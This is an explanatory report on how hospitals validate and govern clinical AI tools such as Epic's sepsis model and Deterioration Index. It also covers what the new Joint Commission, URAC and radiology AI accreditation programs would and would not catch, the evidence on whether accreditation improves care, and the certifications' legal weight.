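A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's setting. If Michigan used Emory's setting of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Its nurses would also get fewer false alarms, so they might well think the software had improved.

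The new version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour after a patient arrives unless it has the result of a routine blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the definition by then and had no blood count, so the researchers excluded them on Epic's advice. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching only 42% of all sepsis cases. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore limits what the software can do, which a reviewer who looked only at the model would miss.

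The model did worse at the two systems that contributed only large referral hospitals, probably because their patients are more complicated and more often develop sepsis after admission. A network that runs both referral and community hospitals would need separate figures for each type.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

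### Warnings that reach a rapid response team

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. RWJBarnabas Health, another New Jersey hospital network, and Rutgers Robert Wood Johnson Medical School studied a different Epic product, the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a patient's risk of serious decline from any cause. They published their results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026.

The index runs from 0 to 100. It uses the patient's whole record, so it can flag someone whose blood pressure and heart rate still look normal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that when a score passes 60, the system sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to patients elsewhere in the hospital.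 It sends no alert if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The network first tried the alerts at its academic medical center, where it adjusted when and how they arrived, and then extended them to ten other hospitals. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported that after the alerts began, the share of these patients who died in the hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 18%. Rapid response teams saw 37.5% of the patients, up from 25.3%, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care.

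The 18% is a drop in the odds of death rather than the death rate, although Pennic called it a cut in mortality. Odds compare the patients who died with those who survived, so they fall faster than the death rate when deaths are common. An 18% drop in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%. That is 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, a reduction of about one in seven.

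The odds fell by 24% in the unadjusted figures and by 18% after adjustment, so the patients in the later period were probably somewhat less ill to begin with.

The study compared patients before and after the change, so the adjustment may have missed other differences between them. Hospitals improve for many reasons over several years. The definition of "high-risk" is also a problem because it depends on the score. Suppose 1,000 patients passed a score of 60 in the earlier period and 231 of them died. Then nurses start recording vital signs more completely, and another 100 patients, who are less ill, also pass 60. If five of them die, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 21.5% even though the alerts have saved nobody.

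A study of the same index in four general medicine units at another academic hospital avoided much of this difficulty. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who were much like them but didn't set off an alert. It found fewer escalations in care among patients just above the threshold, which is better evidence that the alerts themselves made a difference. The study can't show what the alerts did for the most ill patients, whose scores were far above the threshold.

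That study counted a call to the rapid response team as an escalation, and therefore a bad outcome. At RWJBarnabas, more calls were part of the plan. A hospital that tracks these calls on a dashboard therefore has to decide in advance whether it wants the number to rise or fall. Otherwise, it could present either result as a success.

The RWJBarnabas researchers thought the benefit probably came from staff training, greater awareness and the alerts working together. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, credited "the partnership around the algorithm." This is a good argument for reviewing governance, since an outside test of the index alone would have missed most of what the network did. A reviewer could ask who carries the phone overnight and what happens if that person is already with another patient.

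### What the published requirements would expose

If a hospital still using Epic's original sepsis model applied for the Joint Commission's certification, its inventory of AI tools might be enough to reveal the problem. A reviewer who knew the research could ask why the hospital had not replaced the model, but only if the inventory listed the version. An entry that read just "Epic sepsis alert" would not show that the hospital was using the original model.

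The vendor's test results would help a reviewer less, because the hospital could present Epic's favorable figures. The reviewer would see the weakness in those figures only by asking how Epic had defined sepsis.

Local validation is the requirement most likely to reveal the model's weaknesses, but Joint Commission and CHAI recommend only that hospitals make sure algorithms are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data." Read literally, this would allow a hospital to tune a model without testing it. The four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues had all tuned the new version to their own patients, and the results still differed widely. URAC's user standards do call for testing.

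Many hospitals may have no such test to show a reviewer. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 national study of how hospitals evaluate predictive models, report that health systems commonly start using sepsis tools without validating them internally. The four systems they studied had researchers who could do the validation, but a small hospital with the same software might have one analyst, who also produces the billing reports.

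A hospital that does test its model can still choose a number that makes the model look better than it is. At Michigan, 98% of the patients whom the new version did not flag turned out not to have sepsis. Software that never raised an alarm would have scored 96%, because only about 4% of the patients had sepsis.

The detection rate also depends on the time window. Over a whole visit, the new version caught 60% of Michigan's cases at the chosen setting. When the researchers tested whether each 15-minute score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the figure was 25%. The 60% figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but one that sends a nurse to the bedside immediately needs the 25% figure and the number of false alarms, which at Michigan was 68 for every correct alert in the four-hour window.

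A reviewer without statistical training could still ask how many patients developed sepsis last year, how many of them the software flagged before anyone treated them, how many other patients it flagged, and who decided that these results were good enough. The answers for the original model at Michigan would have been hard to defend.

Monitoring should catch a model that gets worse, but a hospital can easily monitor the wrong thing. The guidance suggests a dashboard, and the simplest one would show how many alerts went out and how quickly nurses answered them. Nurses at this hospital could answer every alert immediately even if the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. To count the misses, someone has to start with the patients who developed sepsis and check whether the model issued alerts for them.

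Even then, the alerts can influence the answer. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose an alert goes off for a woman whose kidneys are failing because she is dehydrated. The alert prompts her doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics as a precaution. She now meets the definition, so the false alarm counts as a success. A patient whose sepsis is missed by both the software and the doctors is not counted as having sepsis.

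The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to the new version and found no significant change. A hospital could do the same with its own records. Better still, it could run a new tool silently for some months before clinicians saw any alerts. The four health systems couldn't run both versions silently because their staff already relied on the alerts for patient care.

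Interviews with staff would quickly reveal false alarms, because a nurse who has answered eight alerts and found one case of sepsis will probably say so. But interviews are poor at finding missed cases, because a nurse has no reason to connect a patient's deterioration with an alert that never came. A weak model could also be harder to notice if staff treat its output as one more data point, as the emergency nurse at Hackensack Meridian did, because staff who give an alert little weight have less reason to complain when it is wrong.

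A check for bias could also miss the problem, because a model that missed two thirds of the cases in every group would pass. Wong and colleagues compared the new version's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from different rates of sepsis. That result is reassuring if the model works reasonably well overall.

The hospital could meet most of the other recommendations without learning anything about the model's accuracy. It could encrypt the data, train every nurse to read the score, tell patients about the software and report to its board each quarter. These steps are worth taking for any tool, and training was probably part of the benefit at RWJBarnabas.

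Neither program has announced a minimum level of accuracy, so a hospital that tested the original model and got results like Michigan's might keep using it and still pass. In 2021 a hospital could reasonably justify this by saying it had nothing better, but that justification is much weaker now that Epic offers a better version.

### The radiology program and performance data

The American College of Radiology may come closer to checking results. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), its new accreditation will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Reviewers will assess how a facility tests AI before using it and monitors it afterward, along with governance, security, technical integration and training. The program will cover software that the FDA regulates and some that it doesn't.

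The American College of Radiology had planned its AI accreditation program for some time. Radiology Business reported in *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* that the college needed a formal practice standard before it could start, as well as enough experts to act as peer reviewers. Reviewers who know imaging AI should be better able than general hospital surveyors to question a validation study, but there may not be many of them.

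The American College of Radiology approved the standard at its 2026 annual meeting. In its summary, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the college tells facilities to record the version of every AI tool, test each one locally before using it, and keep the results. Facilities should also watch for drift and define "stop rules" for when to switch a tool off. A stop rule would have been useful for the sepsis model, because to write one, a hospital must decide how many missed cases are acceptable before it knows how many the model misses.

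The college also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that compares the output of AI tools with radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the radiologist's conclusion from each report, with the patient's identity removed. If the software marked bleeding in the brain and the radiologist reported none, the registry records a disagreement, which the facility can investigate. A facility can also compare its results with those of others that use AI for the same purpose. The registry covers 12 conditions, including bleeding in the brain, so a hospital with the bleeding detector from the earlier examples could use it.

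The registry has a weakness like the one in the sepsis studies, because it treats the radiologist's report as the right answer. Suppose the software misses 8 of 100 bleeds and the radiologist finds 6 of those 8. The registry records six disagreements and counts the two bleeds missed by both the software and the radiologist as agreement, although those patients are in the most danger. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the software is accurate if the radiologist saw its mark before writing the report.

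It is unclear whether facilities will have to submit performance data to earn the accreditation, and the American College of Radiology does not appear to have published detailed criteria on its website. The recognition program it has run since 2024 gives some indication. To qualify, a facility must have a way to monitor its models and must register for Assess-AI, according to the college's *Site Attestation Information*. Registering is not the same as sending in data every month, and neither requirement sets a minimum accuracy for a tool. The college planned to retire that program once the accreditation was in place, and it could tighten the rule then.

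Even a strict rule would not apply to the sepsis model, because the program covers only imaging. The program would also be hard to copy for sepsis. Radiologists write down a conclusion for nearly every scan, so a registry can compare it with the software's output with little extra work. Clinicians don't record every 15 minutes whether each patient is developing sepsis, so a hospital has to work that out afterward from cultures, prescriptions and blood tests, and Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed on how to define sepsis.

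## Whether accreditation improves care, and who pays for it

No published study appears to have tested whether patients do better at organizations that hold either AI approval. It is too early for one, since the first organizations passed only in the summer of 2026. The closest evidence comes from ordinary hospital accreditation.

### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

An American hospital that wants Medicare payments can pay a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect it. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared hospitals that took each route, using 4.2 million admissions of older Medicare patients in 2014. Of the 4,400 hospitals, the Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 and other private bodies had accredited 490. State agencies inspected the remaining 1,063.

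The researchers counted deaths and unplanned readmissions within 30 days for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. They adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses and for hospital differences such as size and teaching status. They also compared scores from a national survey of patients.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
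| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating (1 to 5 stars) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant by the researchers' standard: accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, and patients liked the state-inspected hospitals slightly better. The difference in medical deaths, four per 1,000 patients, met the usual threshold for significance but not the stricter one the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. A difference that large would matter a great deal if it were real, so the study is better read as failing to prove a benefit than as ruling one out. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 2015 data, though, the two groups had similar death and readmission rates.

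The two groups of hospitals were also very different. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for such differences.

Every hospital in the study had an outside inspection, so Lam and colleagues measured what private accreditation adds to government inspection rather than the effect of having any inspection. A hospital without AI certification may have no outside review of its AI governance, and certification could therefore, in principle, make more difference than accreditation did in the study.

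The researchers' main explanation for their result, which they offered as a suggestion, was that accreditors had concentrated on structures and procedures, which don't always lead to better outcomes. Both AI programs also concentrate on procedures.

Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon who has chaired the Joint Commission's board, replied that accreditation cannot improve every aspect of quality and that researchers should study the outcomes it is designed to improve. That is fair, and for AI it would mean studying whether certified hospitals find and fix more faults in their tools, a difference that would show up long before any change in death rates.

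Pellegrini also counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 were favorable to accreditation or certification and four were negative. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives a small study the same weight as one of 4,400 hospitals and because researchers are more likely to publish favorable results.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV Healthcare, which visits every year instead of every three years. The two groups did not differ significantly on 23 of 24 measures.

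The exception was deaths from heart failure, which were lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals. With 24 tests at the usual threshold, about one would come out significant by chance. The comparison shows no sign of a benefit from annual visits, but it can't rule one out because Kayfes did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals.

### Deaths during survey weeks

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoided comparing unlike hospitals by comparing each hospital with itself. It used Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 through 2012 to compare the week of an unannounced Joint Commission survey with the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Hospitals don't choose the survey week, and the patients admitted that week were much like those admitted in the surrounding weeks.

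Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was about 12 deaths per 10,000 admissions. It was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, the real drop was bigger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

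Michael Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer, according to Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*. This is plausible, but the researchers could not identify what staff had done differently. They found no significant change in the safety measures they checked, including one type of hospital infection and deaths after cardiac arrest. Healthcare Dive reported that large teaching hospitals might prevent 3,600 deaths if they were as vigilant all year as during inspection week. That estimate assumes that staff can sustain this vigilance.

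The study is the best evidence that a visit from reviewers can change care, but the change disappeared afterward. A review of AI use might have a similar effect on staff. For example, a nurse who expects reviewers to ask about alerts may handle them more carefully.

The AI programs may have less effect, for two reasons. Their reviews are probably announced in advance, so staff may have no reason to be careful except on the appointed day. Also, a sepsis model will miss the same share of patients whether or not a reviewer is present, until someone adjusts or replaces it. Whether that happens depends on the hospital's own monitoring between reviews.

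### What reviews of the research found

*Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023), the broadest recent synthesis, covers 33 reviews of voluntary and mandatory programs around the world. Seventeen of the reviews examined effectiveness, and ten of those proposed links between accreditation and better outcomes, such as shorter stays or fewer deaths. Sixteen examined safety, and most of those were inconclusive. Lewis and Hinchcliff concluded that the impact of hospital accreditation "remains poorly understood."

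Many of the 33 reviews cover the same studies, so together they provide less evidence than 33 independent reviews would. Fourteen included the same randomized trial. Assigning hospitals to accreditation at random removes most of the doubt about whether the results reflect accreditation or the kind of hospital that applies, but there seem to be few such trials. Lewis and Hinchcliff also found that researchers had rarely tried to explain how accreditation would improve care, which makes it hard to predict whether any benefit would extend to a new subject such as AI.

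*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, is more favorable. Of its 24 studies of clinical outcomes, 15 found a positive effect, five found none, and no study found overall harm. Some of the favorable studies found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied more fully with the standards. If the degree of compliance is what matters, the AI approvals omit the most useful information, because the public learns only that an organization passed.

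Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson (2023), in *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare*, again found inconsistent results. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* tracked outcomes before and after accreditation and used a comparison group, a stronger design than measuring outcomes only once. It found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital went up. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks had risen too, which made that explanation less convincing. Mexico's program differs from the American ones, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that accreditation must do some good.

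There is some evidence that outside review can improve care, but little reason to expect a large or lasting effect. Accrediting AI governance will probably improve paperwork and training and may lead to more careful use of the tools, but it probably won't change the tools' accuracy unless the standards require hospitals to measure it.

### The applicant as customer

The fee for either AI approval may be the smaller part of the cost. Brian Anderson, who runs CHAI, described a well-resourced hospital spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Lewis and Hinchcliff found that ordinary accreditation can also take clinicians away from patients, and that the burden is heavier for small organizations. They could not find good evidence on whether the benefits are worth the cost.

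Accreditors have a conflict of interest because applicants pay them, and an accreditor that fails too many applicants may lose customers. The Food and Drug Administration also charges manufacturers for its reviews, but a manufacturer that dislikes a decision can't turn to a competing U.S. regulator. A hospital can switch accreditors or go without an AI certification altogether.

The Joint Commission faced similar criticism well before it reviewed AI. In 2017, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hospitals had kept its approval even after problems emerged. Lam and colleagues cited that article and other press investigations in their study, which they published while Congress was examining the value of accreditation.

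URAC says the committee making the decision doesn't know whose application it is judging. This protects against favoring a large or well-connected company, but it doesn't remove URAC's interest in keeping its standards easy enough to attract plenty of applicants. A committee could judge every company fairly against a standard that nearly all of them meet. Failure rates would help outsiders judge whether this is happening, but they haven't been published.

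The Joint Commission's protections are in its governance. According to The Joint Commission's *Board of Commissioners*, its board has 21 voting members, seven of whom represent the public or serve at large. One of the board's committees oversees audits and a "firewall," which presumably separates accreditation decisions from the organization's consulting and publishing business. But the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and three other professional associations also have representatives on the board, so groups that represent those under review help govern the organization.

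Pressure from hospitals can make standards more practical, as with the dropped rule on AI committees, or weaker, as with the sustainability requirement that became voluntary. There is no evidence that fees drove either change, but an accreditor is unlikely to ignore what its customers will accept.

Other ways of paying for reviews have problems too. If AI vendors paid for reviews of hospitals, the conflict of interest would be worse. Taxpayers could pay, but federal health officials rejected that idea for AI testing in 2025. Paid review looks better if the realistic alternative is no review. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC had seen no need for its own program while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, but that it asked who was looking out for patients after President Trump rescinded the order.

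### CHAI's members, money and critics

CHAI's playbooks shaped the Joint Commission's certification, so the interests of CHAI's members matter even though CHAI doesn't award it. The founding partners CHAI announced in 2024 included four from industry (Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft) and 20 nonprofits, mostly health systems. The chair of its first board came from Mayo Clinic, and other members included Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a vice president of a venture capital firm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system leaders join Microsoft-backed nonprofit*. About three quarters of CHAI's members classify themselves as industry.

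Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI, on undisclosed terms, instead of paying a membership fee.

Critics of CHAI, including the venture capital firm a16z, argued in 2024 that large companies would use it to control which AI products reached the market. No public evidence shows that a technology company changed a particular requirement in the playbooks or the certification. The 2025 guidance is mixed evidence of such influence. Vendors are unlikely to have asked for its advice on audit rights and penalties, but they benefit from its permission to monitor their own products.

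A more specific conflict involves companies that sell software for AI governance. CHAI has partnerships with several, including Signal1, whose product helps hospitals track their AI tools and can produce CHAI's model cards. Hospitals preparing for certification are natural customers for such software. If any of these partners share revenue with CHAI, CHAI would earn more as more hospitals sought the certification it helped design. It is not publicly known whether any do, but CHAI could settle the question by publishing the agreements.

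CHAI's best-known critics have been in the federal government. In October 2025, a few weeks after CHAI and the Joint Commission published their guidance, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, said of CHAI, "They don't speak for us." Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that O'Neill feared start-ups would have to join CHAI to compete. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* quotes his objection to companies having to submit their work "for the analysis of their competitors."

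O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, then wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that CHAI was trying to be a "quasi-regulatory" body and that its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial advice. Two federal health officials were nonvoting members of CHAI's board until July 2024. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised the article and warned against letting CHAI build a "regulatory cartel," according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

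Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the article was a surprise after a series of friendly meetings, and that CHAI had dealt with the government only when asked. He said people had confused CHAI's interest in transparency with a wish to be a regulator or gatekeeper, and added, "We're not that." Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the criticism. Anderson said that no health care provider had left and that several had joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system.

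O'Neill was milder later, saying in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* that companies had a right to team up but could also talk to the government directly, without paying dues to anyone.

Much of the federal criticism was about a plan CHAI had already abandoned, a national network of about 30 laboratories to test AI products. Anderson said the idea collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term. The objection about competitors applies well to those laboratories but poorly to the Joint Commission's certification, because the Joint Commission reviews hospitals and no start-up has to hand its product to a rival.

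O'Neill's worry about pressure to join is better founded. CHAI's frameworks are free to use, but a company that wants to build them into a commercial product needs a license, which CHAI's *Membership Information* lists as a benefit of membership. If certified hospitals come to expect CHAI's forms from every vendor, a small company may find it awkward not to join.

### Why the best prepared apply first

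Lam and colleagues expected hospitals with more resources to choose private accreditation, which should have made accreditation look more effective than it was. Lewis and Hinchcliff likewise noted that voluntary programs attract organizations that already perform well. Hackensack Meridian Health is a good example. When the Joint Commission introduced its sustainability certification, "we were ready for it, because it's just what we do," the network's head of sustainability told Fierce Healthcare. The network also had four years of AI governance behind it before the AI certification.

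Suppose 10 hospitals out of 100 already monitor their AI closely, and their tools miss 10% of the cases they should catch. At the other 90, the tools miss 30%. If only the first 10 apply and all of them pass, certified hospitals will miss cases at a third of the rate of the rest, even though certification has not improved care at any of them. The certificate would still help patients choose a hospital, because it would identify the better ones. But the difference in miss rates wouldn't show whether pushing the other 90 to apply would improve their care.

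Early applicants can still make changes, as RediMinds said it did to its staff training. Well-prepared applicants also show others what evidence they will need. But neither a company with an AI consulting business nor a network with 18 hospitals can show how a rural clinic would manage accreditation.

A randomized trial could separate the effect of certification from the quality of the hospitals that apply for it. Researchers could record the error rates of AI tools at 40 hospitals that want certification, let 20 chosen at random go through the process first, and compare the two groups' error rates a year later. The Joint Commission is in a good position to arrange this while few hospitals are certified, but it would become harder as more of them are.

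A close relationship with the accreditor could also help an organization to be first. Hackensack Meridian has a long relationship with the Joint Commission through its many earlier certifications. The Joint Commission also features the network's sustainability work on its website, in *Hackensack Meridian Health*. The page gives both sides some favorable publicity, but it isn't evidence that the network helped write the AI standards or got an easier review. The network mentioned no role in the standards in its announcement.

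Hackensack Meridian Health has no documented tie to URAC and only an indirect one to CHAI. Google, which supplies the network and has developed algorithms with it, was a founding partner of CHAI, but Google has so many hospital customers that this connection explains very little about how Hackensack Meridian came to be first. The network itself was not one of CHAI's 20 nonprofit founding partners, listed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems, disruptors back AI nonprofit*. Its governance page lists two federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as sources for its framework, but not CHAI.

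## The legal weight of a voluntary AI certification

The Joint Commission's ordinary hospital accreditation has legal force because Medicare accepts it in place of a government inspection. The AI certification has no such role, so if Hackensack Meridian Health lost it, Medicare would pay the network's hospitals as before. The certificate could still matter in a lawsuit, and insurers, regulators or the Joint Commission could give it more force later.

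### Deemed status

Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation, which are minimum federal requirements for areas such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, approves private bodies to accredit hospitals, and it "deems" the hospitals they accredit to have met the conditions without a state inspection.

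Congress wrote the Joint Commission's hospital program into the law when it created Medicare in 1965. A 2008 law ended that status, according to a federal notice on Justia (2009), so the Joint Commission must now apply for approval. Its current approval runs from July 2025 to July 2030. According to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), the Joint Commission's standards must be at least as strict as Medicare's, and it must survey every hospital without warning at least once every 36 months.

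CMS also checks the accreditors' work. CMS (2026) reports that some accreditors told facilities when to expect a survey or sold them consulting shortly before it, and that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them. A new rule on these problems takes effect on June 16, 2027, according to *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards* from America's Essential Hospitals. No federal agency appears to check the AI reviews this way.

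The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* lists eight types of organization that can get deemed status through the commission, from hospitals to rural health clinics, but does not list any AI program. The list seems to predate the AI certification, but an updated list would probably not include it either. Deemed status replaces an inspection against Medicare's conditions, and none of those conditions appears to be specifically about AI, so there is no inspection for the certificate to replace.

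A certification can affect payment even without deemed status. According to the same fact sheet, hospitals need certification to be eligible for payment for two procedures, a type of lung surgery and implanting a heart pump as a permanent treatment. CMS could in theory also require certification as a condition of payment for some use of AI, but it does not appear to have proposed this.

### What the law already requires

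A certificate doesn't change the legal duties of a hospital that uses AI. Under HIPAA, the hospital must have a contract with any vendor that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf, and the contract must require the vendor to protect that information. The hospital must also assess the security risks to its electronic records and notify patients of breaches. An employee who pastes a patient's file into a public chatbot has probably caused a HIPAA violation if the hospital has no such contract with the chatbot's owner.

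A federal rule on discrimination, 45 CFR 92.210, deals more directly with AI. It applies to health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210* reproduces the text. A hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools." It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

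Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the larger regulation that contains it, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation stands.

According to DLA Piper (2024), federal officials intended to read "decision support" broadly, to include risk prediction and resource allocation as well as diagnosis. Software that ranks patients for phone calls from a nurse would therefore fall under the rule. Many such tools use a patient's age, which is enough to trigger the duty to look for discrimination and reduce it.

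However, that duty depends on what information a tool uses, not on how well it works for each group. The hypothetical bleeding detector from earlier sections missed 40% of bleeds in older patients. If it receives only the scan, without the patient's age, the hospital may have no specific duty to identify the tool. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but it is less clear that a higher error rate alone would violate it. A reviewer who asked for error rates by age would be going beyond what the rule plainly requires.

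The FDA's rules on medical devices apply mainly to manufacturers, but hospitals have reporting duties. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties cover AI that counts as a device, such as the bleeding detector, but generally not a program that drafts discharge instructions.

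Some states also require hospitals to tell patients when they use AI. Since January 2025, California has required messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information to include a notice and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 requires health care providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care no later than the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommended telling patients "when appropriate," so a Texas hospital that followed only their guidance could break the law.

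### The federal position since January 2025

Shawn Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC acted because President Trump had rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI. The dates are consistent with his account. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and URAC named members of its advisory committee that April.

The order was a weaker protection than this account implies, because it instructed federal departments, not hospitals. For example, it told the health department to set up a program to track clinical errors caused by AI. Rescinding it ended a plan for more federal oversight but left HIPAA, the discrimination rule and the FDA's powers in place. URAC had already added AI standards to its telehealth accreditation in 2024, while the order was still in force.

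Federal work on medical AI continues and mostly concerns products. On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both, and one that orders a drug by itself would rank high.

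PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether some of these devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. Another proposal would let companies that make the underlying AI models give the FDA confidential information about those models. Device makers often build on models they didn't develop, so they may not be able to supply that information themselves. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) notes that the FDA does something similar when a drug company buys its gel capsules from another manufacturer.

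The FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency does not appear to have proposed a rule since, and a discussion paper creates no duties. A competence test would fill part of the gap that the AI certification leaves, because it would examine the product, but it would cover only devices. The Chamber of Commerce urged the FDA to exclude software outside the legal definition of a device, and the FDA has little power to include it without a new law.

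CMS seems to be moving toward fewer requirements for hospitals. In November 2026 it proposed repealing training requirements on emergency readiness and patient transfers that took effect only in July 2025, according to the investor newsletter *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year* (Gayed, 2026). An agency that is withdrawing such recent rules seems unlikely to write new ones on AI soon.

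### How a voluntary standard could become expected

The Joint Commission could make AI governance close to compulsory without CMS acting, by moving its AI requirements into ordinary hospital accreditation. Accreditors may set stricter standards than Medicare's. When the Joint Commission last applied for approval, one commenter objected that it required door latches and fire ratings that the federal fire code did not, and asked CMS to limit these requirements. CMS replied that the Joint Commission may exceed the federal baseline. The rule that takes effect in 2027 preserves that freedom, according to CHAP's *CMS Posts AO Oversight Final Rule with Comment*.

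Lawyers at the firm Polsinelli predicted in *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (National Law Review, 2025) that the guidance would shape future accreditation surveys and that surveyors might soon ask for evidence of AI governance. They also described the planned playbooks and voluntary certification, both of which have since appeared. The Joint Commission has not announced that it will make AI governance a condition of hospital accreditation.

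The Joint Commission would have reasons to hesitate before making its AI standards mandatory. Hospitals forced it to make its sustainability standards voluntary, and a hospital that dislikes a new requirement can move to another approved accreditor. The case for requiring AI standards is stronger than it was for greenhouse gas standards, because a faulty AI tool can injure a patient directly, but complying would also cost small hospitals more.

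Malpractice insurers could act sooner by asking about AI governance on their application forms and charging certified hospitals less. To set a discount, though, they would want evidence that certified hospitals have fewer or cheaper claims, and none exists because only one network is certified. No insurer appears to have announced a certification discount or requirement.

Contracts are a more likely route for URAC's program. A health plan that already asks its pharmacies for URAC accreditation could also ask for the AI approval, and a hospital could ask its software vendors for it. States could also refer to the approvals in their licensing rules. The Joint Commission says that at least one agency in every state already relies on some Joint Commission approval. There is no public sign that any state or major buyer has done this for AI.

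Courts could raise expectations of hospitals without a new rule. In a negligence case, a jury decides whether a hospital took reasonable care, and accreditation standards can help it decide. The best-known example is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. A college football player lost his leg after hospital staff failed to respond to signs that his cast was cutting off circulation. The court let the jury consider accreditation standards as evidence of what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but it did not treat them as conclusive.

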